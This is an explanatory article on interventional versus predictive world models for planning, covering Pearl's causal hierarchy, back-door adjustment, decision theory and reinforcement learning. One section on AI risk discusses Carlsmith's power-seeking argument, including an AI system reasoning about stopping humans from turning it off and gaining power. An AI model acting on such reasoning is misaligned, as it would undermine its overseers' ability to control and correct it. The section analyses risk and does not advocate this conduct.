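# Does Planning Need Causal Knowledge? Interventional and Predictive World Models

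## Planning, world models and the difference between seeing and doing

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, planning means choosing an action by predicting the outcome of each one available and comparing the predictions. A planner therefore needs a world model, which is whatever in a system lets it predict how its environment will develop. A chess program holds part of its world model explicitly, as the rules of the game. In other systems, the world model may be evident only from their behavior.

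Many AI systems now learn their world models from recordings, such as text people wrote, video they shot, and logs of what people or machines did. These recordings are a good guide to which things usually occur together. A planner needs to predict what would happen if it acted, which can differ from what usually happens in the recordings. Researchers disagree about how much this difference matters. Some think an agent that plans well must have causal knowledge, meaning knowledge of what its interventions would bring about. Others think good predictions of what comes next, given the situation and the action, are enough, without any separate causal machinery. Researchers also disagree about whether a system that has only read or watched can learn the causal knowledge it would need.

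### What a planner has to predict

*Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) describes a simple planner that starts from the present state and a handful of candidate actions. It runs each candidate through a forward model, a world model that predicts the next state from a state and an action. It simulates the action at the first step and no further action for a few steps. The planner rejects every candidate whose predicted course breaks a safety condition at any step, then picks the remaining one that best meets the goal. If none remain, it takes no action and defers. Madapathi's motivating example is a coding agent whose database migration is valid and matches the user's request, but silently drops a constraint that other services depend on. The harm arrives one or two steps later, so the planner catches it only if the forward model correctly predicts the action's indirect effects.

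A planner needs to predict what would happen if it took an action itself. The actions in a record were taken by others, usually for reasons that can also affect the outcome. For example, people who call an ambulance are more likely to die that day than people who don't, because serious illness and injury lead to both calls and deaths. A planner that treated this difference as the effect of calling would avoid calling an ambulance.

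Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, argued that ordinary probability theory cannot represent the distinction between seeing and doing. Given a probability distribution over states of the world, Bayes' rule determines how a reasoner should revise its beliefs after any observation. Pearl points out in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (2013), a paper dating from 1994, that the same distribution does not determine how beliefs should change after an action. In his example, one person reports having seen a barometer at a certain reading, and another reports having pushed it to that reading. Conditioning on "the reading is x" treats the two reports alike, although only the first is evidence about a coming storm.

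Engineers worked around this by adding the agent's own manipulation to the model as another variable, "squeezing the barometer", and conditioning on it. Pearl accepted that this works but thought it clumsy, because the designer must foresee every relevant action and give each its own variable. Diagnosing a faulty circuit, for example, would require a variable for every component someone might replace. A learned model that takes the agent's action as an input does something very similar, and those who think conditional prediction is enough for planning have models of that sort in mind.

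### The ladder of causation

Pearl later sorted questions about a system into three levels, often called the ladder of causation. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) names them association, intervention and counterfactuals. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) describes them as seeing, doing and imagining, and renames the ladder the Pearl Causal Hierarchy.

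Association concerns what we can infer about one thing from observing another. For example, we can estimate directly from sales data how likely a customer who buys toothpaste is to buy floss too. This is a conditional probability, P(Y | X), the probability of Y among cases where we observe X. Such an estimate is an observational prediction.

Intervention covers what happens when someone changes something, such as when a shop doubles its price. Pearl writes the probability of Y when somebody sets X to x from outside as P(Y | do(X = x)), and an estimate of this quantity is an interventional prediction. Old sales data can mislead here even if they include price rises, because the shop made those rises under particular market conditions, and customers may respond differently under others.

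Counterfactuals are about what would have happened in a particular past case if something had been different. For example, if Joe left college after two years and earns a certain salary, what would he be earning if he had finished? A planner mostly uses interventions to choose its next action, and uses counterfactuals to evaluate a past decision against what another choice would have led to.

Knowledge from a higher rung settles questions on the lower ones, so someone who can predict the effects of interventions can also predict what follows when nobody intervenes. But Pearl holds that observational data alone do not settle interventional questions, "regardless of how big the data", and the causal hierarchy theorem later made this separation exact. Pearl spent much of his career showing how to get from observational data to interventional predictions by adding assumptions about what causes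 what. *Causal Inference* (2025), a review of the field's main frameworks, likewise treats the need for assumptions beyond those of purely associational analysis as part of what causal inference is.

### Causal graphs and the do-operator

The usual way to write such assumptions down is a causal graph. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from one variable to another marks the first as a direct cause of the second. No chain of arrows may lead back to where it started. The direct causes of a variable are its parents. A causal model adds, for each variable, its probabilities given its parents, and the product of these terms gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

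P(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ | parents of V₁) × … × P(vₙ | parents of Vₙ)

The do-operator changes this product. Normally, a variable takes its value from its parents. An intervention do(X = x) instead fixes X at x, which removes the term for X and leaves every other term unchanged. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) define a graph as causal if this rule, the truncated factorisation formula, gives the right answer for every possible intervention. On the graph, the intervention erases the arrows that point into X.

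In the barometer's graph, air pressure has one arrow to the mercury and another to the storm. Seeing the mercury fall is evidence of low pressure, which makes a storm likely. Pushing the mercury down erases the arrow from pressure to mercury, so the reading no longer carries information about the pressure, and the chance of a storm does not change. Air pressure is a confounder, a common cause that makes two things correlated even if neither affects the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) uses the same case to explain why a simple theory of causes as probability-raisers fails, because by that test the falling mercury would count as a cause of the storm. A planner's data can mislead when an action and its apparent outcome share a common cause. The action may well affect the outcome, but the confounder distorts the estimate of the effect's size or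 even its sign.

The method assumes that an intervention overrides one mechanism and leaves the others unchanged. When this holds, a reasoner can work out the effects of untried interventions, including several at once, by combining the remaining mechanisms. If an intervention has side effects, the model has to represent them.

Decision theory can state the planner's task in the same notation. A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses actions from what it has observed. Richens and Everitt write the expected utility of a policy π as

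E[U | do(D = π(observations))]

where D is the agent's decision and U its utility. The best policy is the one that makes this quantity largest, and an agent's regret is how far its own policy falls short of that. The "do" is there because the agent sets D itself.

### An example in full

Suppose a hospital has records on 1,000 patients with some disease. Half are severe cases when they arrive and half are mild. Doctors give a drug to 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones. Among severe patients, 50% recover with the drug and 30% without it. Among mild patients, 95% recover with it and 80% without it.

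| | Took the drug | Recovered | Went without | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe (500) | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| Mild (500) | 100 | 95 (95%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| All (1,000) | 500 | 295 (59%) | 500 | 350 (70%) |

The drug helps severe patients by 20 percentage points and mild patients by 15. Yet in the bottom row, patients who took it recovered less often, 59% against 70%. The reason is who took it. Severe cases make up 80% of the patients on the drug and only 20% of the patients without it. As a calculation, with X for the drug, Y for recovery and Z for severity, the observational prediction is

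P(Y | X = x) = Σ_z P(Y | X = x, Z = z) P(Z = z | X = x)

This comes to 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 95% = 59% with the drug and 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 80% = 70% without it.

Now let the planner decide for everyone. Severity affects both who gets the drug and who recovers, and the drug affects recovery, so the graph has the arrows Z → X, Z → Y and X → Y. The full product is P(z) P(x | z) P(y | x, z). Setting X from outside removes the middle term, which described the doctors' habits. What remains, summed over the two levels of severity, is

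P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(Y | X = x, Z = z) P(Z = z)

This is the back-door adjustment formula. It uses the same recovery rates within each group as before, but weights them by each group's share of all patients. Severe patients make up half of all patients, so both weights are 0.5 whatever the drug decision. If everyone gets the drug, the recovery rate is 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 95% = 72.5%. If no one gets it, the recovery rate is 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 80% = 55%.

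A planner that compared the recovery rates of 59% and 70% would stop the drug and expect 700 recoveries per 1,000 patients. It would get 550, 95 fewer than the doctors achieved by their own judgement and 175 fewer than treating everyone would achieve. More records of the same kind would not correct the mistake, because they would only make the estimates of those two rates more precise.

We can also reach the corrected figures without drawing a causal diagram. *Causal inference I recommend the classical approach* (2019), a post on Columbia University's statistics blog, recommends starting from a hypothetical controlled experiment in which the experimenter assigns the treatment, and then asking how the groups in the real data differed before treatment. Here they differed in severity. In a randomised trial, a coin toss would decide who gets the drug, so severity would no longer influence the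 choice, and a plain comparison of the two groups would give about 72.5% and 55%.

### When the adjustment works

A back-door path is a path between treatment and outcome that begins with an arrow pointing into the treatment, such as X ← Z → Y. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1*, a tutorial on causal diagrams, gives two conditions that a set of adjustment variables must meet. No variable in the set may be an effect of the treatment, and together the variables must block every back-door path. Severity on arrival meets both conditions.

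The table cannot show whether a variable meets these conditions. Keep every number above, but let Z stand for a complication that appears the day after treatment. The drug now causes the complication, which occurs in 80% of the patients who take it and 20% of those who do not, and the complication lowers the chance of recovery. The arrow between X and Z now runs from X to Z. Erasing the arrows into X changes nothing, because there are none, so the correct interventional predictions are 59% recovery with the drug and 70% without it. The planner should withhold the drug. The same table therefore supports opposite decisions under two different graphs. Pearl points out that because this three-variable graph has an arrow between every pair of variables, it has no testable implications, and the estimate depends entirely on the assumptions used to draw it. Choosing between the graphs requires other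 knowledge, such as the fact that the nurse recorded severity before anyone prescribed anything.

If nobody had recorded severity, only the bottom row would remain, which shows that half the patients took the drug and that 59% of them recovered, compared with 70% of the others. A hospital where doctors toss a coin to decide who gets the drug, and where the drug does harm, would produce the same row. The drug's effect is not identifiable from such data, because no amount of it could distinguish the two hospitals. An effect is identifiable when the available data and assumptions fix it uniquely, so that enough data of that kind would reveal it.

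The example also gives some support to the view that prediction is enough. If the planner sees each patient's severity before it decides, it can find the answer in the upper rows, where the drug does better in both. Pearl's 1994 paper proves the general result that once a reasoner knows the values of all of X's parents, it makes no difference whether X took its value naturally or by intervention. Madapathi concludes from this that the observational and interventional predictions are the same for a planner whose model takes in the whole state and the chosen action, as long as no hidden factor influences both that action and its result. A model trained on logged interactions can then learn the correct predictions, provided the logs cover the relevant states and actions. Much of the disagreement is about how often real planners meet these conditions.

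### Passive data and observational data

Passive data are easily confused with observational data. Data are passive for a learner if the learner's own actions did not produce them, and observational if nobody intervened on the variables of interest. Hospital records are both. A published drug trial is passive for everyone who reads it but not observational, because the researchers assigned the treatment at random.

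In the strict sense used here, "intervened" means that the treatment was decided by something unconnected to the patient's condition, such as a coin toss. The doctors in the example prescribed the drug based on severity, so their choice was part of the system under study, and their records count as observational for the question of what the drug does.

Pearl's wording tends to merge passive data with observational data. The 1994 paper glosses passive observations as nonexperimental ones, and the 2018 paper says that passive observations alone cannot yield interventional knowledge. That claim is sound for hospital records but needs more care for a language model, which learned by predicting a vast body of text. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, object that passive data need not be strictly observational. They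 note that the data in a scientific paper do not become observational because someone reads the paper instead of writing it. Text from the internet is passive data for the model, but it contains experiments, accounts of people debugging software, and explanations of why a fix worked, so a good part of it records interventions.

That removes one quick argument against learning causes from text. It leaves open how much a system learns from such reports, and whether it can use them in decisions that no report covers.

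### Why the question matters for AI risk

Planning is central to arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is concerned with systems that have advanced capabilities, are strategically aware, and engage in agentic planning, which means pursuing objectives by making and carrying out plans based on models of the world. This definition does not mention causes, but Carlsmith explains that we tend to think of such planning as using a model that represents causal relationships between actions and outcomes. He does not require any particular algorithm or form of representation, only that the system fits this picture closely enough for an observer to use it to predict the system's behaviour. By that standard he counts MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game and plans with it, and excludes thermostats. For a system like GPT-3,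 trained to predict human text, he thinks the outputs need not reveal whether the system is planning in this sense.

Strategic awareness requires models good enough to represent "the causal upshot of gaining and maintaining" power over people and the real-world environment. Carlsmith's test questions include what would happen if the system had more computing power, and what would happen if it tried to stop humans from turning it off. These questions are about interventions, and a system trained on text will have few or no records of its own attempts to learn from. If it can still work out good answers from what people have written, it could be strategically aware before it has ever acted in the world. Developers would have more control over when it becomes strategically aware if it can only learn the answers by acting, because they decide what it gets to try.

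This raises the question of whether an agent needs interventional knowledge to plan, or whether good conditional predictions are enough. If it does need interventional knowledge, a second question is where it can get it. The possible sources are its own actions, other people's experiments, and observational data combined with correct assumptions about what causes what.

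## The view that planning needs causal knowledge

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright (1979), in *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies*, based her case for causal knowledge on a letter from TIAA, a company that insured college teachers. TIAA wrote that its policyholders live longer on average than customers of commercial insurers, but that she would not live longer if she owned a policy. Presumably college teachers tend to live longer whoever insures them.

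Cartwright took it as an objective fact that buying life insurance is a poor way to lengthen one's life. She compared this with the discovery by canal builders in Central America that spraying oil on the swamps stopped malaria from spreading, while burying contaminated blankets did nothing. That was true whatever the builders believed or wanted. Bertrand Russell had argued that the only laws of nature are laws of association, which describe how often things occur together. Cartwright replied that such laws are not enough to distinguish effective strategies from ineffective ones.

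Decision theorists customarily counted a strategy S as effective for a goal G if P(G | S) > P(G). By that test, buying a TIAA policy is an effective way to live longer. Cartwright proposed comparing cases that are alike in every other cause of the goal. If K₁, K₂ and so on are the possible combinations of those other causes, S is effective when

Σⱼ P(G | S, Kⱼ) P(Kⱼ) > Σⱼ P(G | Kⱼ) P(Kⱼ)

The left side has the same form as the back-door adjustment in the hospital example. Every term is an ordinary probability, but Cartwright argues that we need causal knowledge to choose the K's. Suppose smokers exercise more than other people, and exercise protects the heart more than smoking harms it. If we leave exercise out of the K's, smoking will look good for the heart.

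Including a factor that is not a cause can do as much damage. Berkeley's graduate school admitted a smaller share of women than of men, though the rates were about equal in most departments. The overall gap arose because women tended to apply to departments that rejected more of their applicants. People accepted this as a defence against the charge of discrimination, since applying to a crowded department does make rejection more likely. Nobody would have accepted it if the gap had disappeared when the applicants were sorted by roller-skating ability, even if the arithmetic had been identical. Cartwright argues that such correlations are not always accidents of limited data, because they sometimes persist over time and pass any statistical test we are willing to set. She concludes that "the objectivity of strategies requires the objectivity of causal laws."

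The problem disappears when a strategy is uncorrelated with the other causes of the goal, because her formula then reduces to the plain conditional probability. Her argument therefore matters to a planner only if the actions in its data are correlated with other causes of its goal.

### Pearl's argument about learning machines

In 2018, Pearl applied similar reasoning to machine learning and classed deep learning with curve-fitting, on the first rung, association. Some researchers objected that curve-fitting maximises the fit to the data, whereas deep learning tries to avoid overfitting, which means matching the training data so closely that predictions on new data suffer. Pearl replied that "the nature of our objective function does not matter." A system stays on the first rung if it optimises some property of the observed data and refers to nothing else. If two possible worlds would produce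 the same data, any score computed from the data is the same in both, so optimising the score cannot reveal which world the system is in.

Pearl writes that AI planners gain interventional knowledge by carrying out the actions available to them, much as children do by playing. He thinks learning machines in 2018 lacked a way to answer questions about interventions they had never encountered, such as a ban on cigarettes. He illustrates the difference with a comparison from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. Babylonian astronomers used black-box methods and predicted the sky more accurately than the Greeks did. The Greeks speculated about mechanisms, often wildly, and Pearl credits this habit with leading Eratosthenes to measure the radius of the Earth.

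### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved a theorem about the separation between the rungs. They work with structural causal models, which are more detailed than the causal models described earlier. In these models, a function computes each variable from its parents and from unobserved background factors, which have a probability distribution. Such a model determines the answer to every question on all three rungs.

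For a given model, a higher rung "collapses" to a lower one if every model that agrees with it on the lower rung also agrees with it on the higher. The causal hierarchy theorem states that the models for which any collapse occurs have measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability 0 of having a collapse.

For a planner, the important step is from observation to intervention, and the result holds there without exception. For every model, there is another that produces exactly the same observational data but predicts a different outcome for some intervention. If the variables in the original model depend on each other, the proof uses a second model with no arrows between them, in which a single hidden common cause produces the whole pattern in the data. The word "almost" is needed only for the step from interventions to counterfactuals, where *A Topological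 Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) gives fully deterministic systems as an exception.

Two variables are enough to show the problem. Suppose a control panel has two lamps, X and Y. Each is on half the time, and they match 90% of the time.

| | Y on | Y off |
|---|---|---|
| X on | 45% | 5% |
| X off | 5% | 45% |

Three different wirings could produce the table above. In the first, X comes on at random half the time and Y copies it with 90% reliability, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.9. In the second, X copies Y, so switching X on by hand does nothing to Y, and P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = P(Y = 1) = 0.5. In the third, a hidden timer drives both lamps, and the probability is again 0.5.

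Suppose an agent wants Y lit and must pay a small fee to switch X on. It should pay only if X drives Y. Watching the lamps for longer will not change how likely the agent thinks each wiring is, because every possible sequence of observations has the same probability under both.

The data do rule out some answers. Switching X on changes nothing in the half of cases where X was already on, and Y is lit in 90% of them, or 45% of all cases. The data don't show whether Y would be lit in the other half if we switched X on, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) must lie between 0.45 and 0.95. By the same reasoning, P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) lies between 0.05 and 0.55. These ranges overlap, so with a suitable hidden cause, switching X off could be the better choice.

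Adding a third variable may not reveal the direction of causation. Bareinboim and colleagues compare a chain in which X affects Z and Z affects Y with the same chain reversed. The two produce identical data, and in both, X and Y are independent once Z is known. If each link flips the value 10% of the time, setting X to 1 makes Y = 1 with probability 0.82 in the original chain and 0.5 in the reversed one.

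*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs a family of systems in which a short description of fixed length is enough to answer every observational question. Even with infinite observational data, the number of additional bits needed to answer the interventional questions grows with the square of the number of variables. These are worst cases, and typical systems may need fewer. The problem also arises in deterministic models. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) studies deterministic models that agree on everything in one individual's recorded history but disagree about interventions.

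### What the theorem does not say

The theorem is about what the data determine when the learner makes no other assumptions. Bareinboim and colleagues warn that it doesn't prove causal inference is impossible in general, and much of their paper is about assumptions that make causal inference possible.

Knowing the time order helps. If Y always lights up a second after X, then Y is not causing X, but a hidden timer could still be causing both. If the agent also knows there is no hidden common cause, the answer has to be 0.9.

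A learner may also have an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some hypotheses over others that fit the data equally well. With the right bias, observation can be enough. Ibeling and Icard cite a result that a system can be learned from observational data alone if it has no hidden common causes and every effect is a linear function of its causes plus random noise that does not follow a bell curve. But this works only if the world is such a system.

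Weaker assumptions can work if there are more variables. Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, gives the example of anxiety, weight and high blood pressure. Suppose anxiety and weight are uncorrelated, but each is correlated with blood pressure. If blood pressure caused both anxiety and weight, those two should be correlated, so the natural conclusion is that they both affect blood pressure instead. This reasoning assumes that correlated variables have some causal link, that uncorrelated ones have none, and that the study includes all common causes. If social class affects both anxiety and blood pressure, the same correlations could appear without anxiety having any effect on blood pressure.

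The theorem also does not restrict what someone can learn from records of experiments, such as a log of when an engineer switched X on by hand. Lampinen and colleagues pointed out that text contains many such records. Pearl has since acknowledged that language models learn from text written by people who already have causal models.

Defenders of prediction can reply that all learning needs assumptions. Ibeling and Icard themselves compare their results to the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no method can learn from data without assuming something about where the data came from. However, if a bad assumption spoils a system's predictions, more data of the same kind will expose the errors, but an agent that wrongly assumes that X drives Y will still predict the lamps perfectly as long as it only watches.

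The theorem also does not establish that planning needs causal knowledge. It proves that observational data never settle every interventional question, but a planner needs only the answers that affect its choice. Sometimes the records supply those answers, as they did for the hospital planner that saw each patient's severity. The theorem does not establish how often this happens.

### Why a more expressive network does not help

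Neural networks can approximate any function, but that does not ensure that a large network trained on enough observational data will learn the true causal model. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) defines neural causal models, which are structural causal models whose functions are neural networks, and proves that for any structural causal model, some neural causal model matches it on all three rungs. It also proves that the hierarchy theorem still applies. A network flexible enough to represent the true model can also represent its rivals, and training on observational data does not favor the true one. With the lamps, a more expressive network can represent more of the possible wirings, but this does not help identify the actual wiring.

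Their remedy is to supply the causal graph, including which variables may share hidden causes, and to allow only networks consistent with it. To test whether an effect is identifiable, they train two networks to fit the data, one making the effect as large as possible and the other as small as possible. If the two results match, the data and the graph determine the effect. If the graph for the lamps has an arrow from X to Y and allows a hidden common cause, the results from perfectly trained networks would differ, at 0.95 and 0.45.

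Xia and colleagues tested the method on simulated data from eight small graphs, four with an identifiable effect and four without. The gap between the two networks shrank towards zero in the identifiable cases and stayed large in the others. On the four identifiable graphs, they also trained an ordinary generative model without the causal constraints and treated its observational predictions as interventional ones. With more samples, this model matched the data more closely, but it still got the effect wrong on every graph except the one where the two kinds of prediction coincide. The researchers supplied the correct graph in every test, so the results show how much having the graph helps a learner, but not how a learner could find it.

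### What the view predicts

If this view is right, better prediction will not always produce better plans. If a planner learns from observational data in which a hidden factor influenced both the actions and their results, its mistakes about the effects of those actions should persist even with more data, a larger network and more accurate predictions. Two systems that predict the data equally well could also differ greatly in how well they plan. Those who think conditional prediction is enough expect such mistakes to fade once the model observes enough of the situation, because little would then remain hidden.

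The two sides also disagree about new actions and changed conditions. Pearl argues that a system needs a causal model to cope when its environment changes, because associations do not show which mechanism has changed. Richens and Everitt later proved a theorem along these lines. On this view, a system that reliably predicts the results of untried actions must have some form of causal knowledge. The rival view is that a good enough predictor could do the same without separate causal knowledge.

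## The view that conditional prediction is enough

Some philosophers and many engineers think a planner does not need separate causal knowledge if its conditional predictions are good enough. The philosophers defend a theory of rational choice that does not mention causes. The engineers build agents that learn to predict the next state from the current state and action, and use those predictions to choose actions. Both rely on the same mathematics, which also shows when the view fails.

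### Choosing the act that would be the best news

Evidential decision theory is the view that an agent should choose the act it would most like to learn that it had performed. The philosopher Ellery Eells, in *Causal Decision Theory*, describes this as choosing the act that would be the best possible evidence of good outcomes. If S₁, S₂ and so on are the possible states of the world, and D measures how desirable a result is, the value of an act A is

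V(A) = Σᵢ D(Sᵢ & A) P(Sᵢ | A)

*Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan, 2023) compares this with a formula from causal decision theory that uses P(Sᵢ) instead of P(Sᵢ | A). In the causal formula, the states are hypotheses about how outcomes depend on the agent's acts, and choosing an act does not change how likely the agent thinks each hypothesis is.

The standard objection to evidential decision theory is that it leads to bad choices when a correlation is spurious. Ismael and Price, in *Two Bits of Noûs From 1979*, point out that this objection parallels Cartwright's argument about effective strategies. In the usual example, the smoking lesion, smoking is harmless, but a gene (a lesion in some versions) causes both lung cancer and a taste for cigarettes. Smokers therefore get cancer more often, so smoking is evidence of a higher cancer risk. A naive evidentialist who would enjoy smoking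 abstains for this reason, although abstaining does nothing to prevent cancer.

### The tickle defence

Eells replied that the agent has more evidence than this. In decision theory, beliefs and desires determine what an agent does, so the gene can affect the act only by affecting them. An agent that knows its own beliefs and desires therefore learns nothing more about the gene from its act. The argument is called the tickle defence, after a thought experiment in which a tickle in the agent's little finger reveals the hidden fact.

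In an invented example, half of 1,000 people carry the gene. Cigarette cravings affect 80% of carriers and 20% of non-carriers. Of the people with cravings, 90% smoke, compared with 10% of those without. Cancer develops in 20% of carriers, whether or not they smoke, and in no non-carriers.

| | Smokers | With cancer | Non-smokers | With cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craving (500) | 450 | 72 (16%) | 50 | 8 (16%) |
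| No craving (500) | 50 | 2 (4%) | 450 | 18 (4%) |
| All (1,000) | 500 | 74 (14.8%) | 500 | 26 (5.2%) |

In the bottom row, cancer is more common among smokers, but in each of the upper rows it is equally common among smokers and non-smokers. An agent who notices a craving should expect a 16% chance of cancer whether or not it smokes. If the agent enjoys smoking, the evidential formula now favours smoking, as the causal formula already did.

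Khan sets out the general argument. Let T be a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires, and C the common cause. If C influences the act only through T, then

P(A | T & C) = P(A | T & not-C)

Independence is symmetric, so for an agent that knows T, the act carries no information about C, and therefore none about the states that C produces. So P(S | A & T) = P(S | T), and the two theories recommend the same act.

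The defence fails if the common cause also influences the act in another way. If the gene also made people light cigarettes absent-mindedly, then among people with a craving, smokers would carry it more often than non-smokers. A gene that changed how people turn desires into decisions would have a similar effect. Eells thought an agent could discount that possibility, because its training and the other sources of its rationality would have far more influence than the gene.

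It is also unclear how an agent comes to know T. Simon Huttegger, building on work by Brian Skyrms, modelled deliberation as a process in which the agent gradually discovers which option it is leaning towards. Khan applied this model to the Death in Damascus puzzle. In the puzzle, Death has predicted which of two cities a traveller will be in, so whichever city she leans towards, the other looks safer. Whether evidential and causal reasoning agree in this puzzle depends on further assumptions about how the traveller's self-knowledge develops.

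### The agent's own standpoint

Huw Price, another philosopher, based his defence on what it is to make a decision. In *Agency and probabilistic causality* (1991), he argued that a probabilistic theory of causation can avoid counting spurious causes if it appeals to agency and effective strategies. The relevant probabilities are those an agent would use when supposing that it performs the act freely, from scratch. From that standpoint, smoking is not a sign of the gene, because the agent does not treat its own choice as one of the gene's effects. Price proposed that A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way to bring about B, with effectiveness measured by these probabilities.

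An agent that assumes nothing earlier influenced its act has, in effect, erased the arrows into A, which sounds very much like do(A). Price argued that the appeal to agency is legitimate even for someone who thinks causal relations are objective. In *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (2011), he supported a modest subjectivism about causation, modelled on David Lewis's suspicion that only a subjectivist can understand objective chance. Whether agency or causation comes first matters little to someone building a planner, because the planner needs the same numbers either way.

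In *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Ahmed (2014) grants that there are causal relations but argues that beliefs about them have no special role in decision. He holds that an agent should care how strongly an act indicates an outcome, regardless of whether the act causes the outcome or is only a symptom of it. Weirich (2015), reviewing the book, describes the choice as one between aiming for good effects and aiming for good news, which usually recommend the same act. Ahmed accepts few realistic cases in which they recommend different acts. Those cases are versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which two people are so alike that each one's choice is evidence of the other's. An evidentialist would cooperate and a causalist would defect, and it is not obvious that either is wrong.

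### Interventions as conditioning on more

Pearl thought it clumsy to add "squeezing the barometer" to a model as a separate variable. Several recent authors defend a general version of this approach, arguing that an interventional prediction is an ordinary conditional probability over a larger set of variables.

*Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner, 2025) uses the example of a survey of aspirin and headaches. People with worse headaches take more aspirin, and worse headaches also last longer. In the paper's illustrative numbers, doubling someone's dose halves the expected length of their headache, but people in the survey who took twice as much aspirin had headaches that lasted about 55% longer.

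They replace the do-operator with one probability distribution that covers both the survey and a hypothetical world in which someone assigns the dose. They assume that headaches are equally severe in both worlds, that a given dose has the same effect on a given headache in both, and that the assigned dose does not depend on severity. Ordinary probability theory then gives the effect of the dose.

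Mlodozeniec and colleagues trace the dispute to the word "statistical", which some writers reserve for associations among observed variables. They also accept that causal questions require substantial modelling assumptions. In their example, the three assumptions serve the same purpose as a causal graph, and the data alone cannot confirm them, as with the hospital table.

Huber, in *Intervening is Conditioning*, starts from the rule that an agent should use all its evidence. In the barometer case, the evidence includes the fact that someone pushed the mercury to x. The agent should therefore condition on the reading while holding fixed the background factors u, which determine everything else in the model:

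Pₓ(v) = Σ_u P(v | x, u) P(u)

This is the back-door formula with all the background factors in place of severity. On Huber's account, causal decision theory becomes a kind of evidential decision theory in which the agent's evidence includes the fact that the agent itself brought about the act. The formula requires only a division of the variables into background factors and the rest, not a causal graph. A learner would still struggle to use the formula because it rarely observes the background factors. Fixing them all also fixes X, so the formula may require probabilities conditional on something that never happens. Huber notes that such probabilities can be undefined and assumes some remedy is available.

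Daniel Herrmann, Aydin Mohseni, Benjamin Levinstein and Bruce Rushing address the causal hierarchy theorem directly. In a talk on this work, *A Bayesian Reduction of Causation in Causal Models*, Mohseni (2025) disputed that the theorem proves causal statements irreducible to probabilistic ones. He announced a general reduction of interventional statements to probabilistic ones within the same structural causal models. He also announced a causal counterpart to a theorem by Bruno de Finetti, who proved that anyone who thinks the order of a series of coin tosses is irrelevant reasons as if the coin had a fixed but unknown bias. The causal version would similarly recover talk of mechanisms from an agent's probabilities.

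Such a reduction and the hierarchy theorem can both be correct. The theorem concerns what can be learned from the recorded variables when nobody intervenes. If we add a variable for whether someone switched lamp X on by hand, the probability that Y lights up given that someone did is an ordinary conditional probability. But an agent that has only watched lamps nobody touched has no cases from which to estimate that probability. The reduction is therefore more useful for explaining what causal claims mean than for explaining how a system could learn them from observational data.

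### Why an ordinary transition model can be enough

Engineers reach the same view through reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by letting it act and rewarding good results. Many such agents learn a transition function, P(s′ | s, a), the probability of each next state s′ given the current state s and the action a. A planner needs P(s′ | s, do(a)), which equals P(s′ | s, a) under a precise condition.

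Let s be what the agent observes before acting, and u everything else that affects the next state. Then

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_u P(s′ | s, a, u) P(u | s, a)

P(s′ | s, do(a)) = Σ_u P(s′ | s, a, u) P(u | s)

The two lines differ only in the weights on u. Seeing an action can be a clue to u, as a prescription is a clue to how ill a patient is. Setting the action from outside gives no such clue. By Bayes' rule, the weights are related as follows:

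P(u | s, a) = P(u | s) × P(a | s, u) / P(a | s)

Suppose s includes everything that drives both the action and the outcome. Given s, the remaining factors u do not affect which action occurs, so P(a | s, u) = P(a | s). The fraction then equals 1 and the weights match, so P(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, do(a)).

This is back-door adjustment within a single state, like reading one of the upper rows of the hospital table. The only other requirement is that the action sometimes occurs in that state, so that there are cases to learn from.

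Pearl showed that seeing and doing are equivalent once all of an action's direct causes are known. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) applies this result to reinforcement learning. The tickle defence is another application, since the agent conditions on its craving, which is a direct cause of smoking.

An agent that explores at random meets the condition no matter how little it observes, because a random number generator picks the action and so P(a | s, u) is the same for every u. Given enough time, random exploration also leads the agent to try every action in every state it keeps returning to.

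Schulte and Poupart extend the argument to agents that choose less randomly while they learn, because such an agent is "transparent to itself" and knows the causes of its own actions. Eells needed a similar premise about people, but it is easier to defend for a program because engineers can log every input to its decisions. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also derives that there is no hidden confounding when agents learn from their own actions, and uses this to justify evaluating one policy with data collected under another.

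Schulte and Poupart illustrate the condition with a hockey player who shoots only when healthy and close to the goal. These shots score when the goalkeeper is unfit, which is half the time. The player knows their own health, so they can correctly expect half of these shots to score. A coach who sees the player's position but not their health also finds that close shots score half the time. But if the coach orders the player to shoot whenever they are close, only a quarter of the shots score, because the player is injured half the time and never scores when injured.

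In a later version, *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?* (2025), Schulte and Poupart state the condition as a test of whether the learner could carry out the policy that produced the data. The coach could not, because "shoot when healthy" requires knowing the player's health. In their 2024 paper, they say this problem does not arise with records of master-level Go games, which DeepMind used in the first phase of training AlphaGo, because the whole board is visible.

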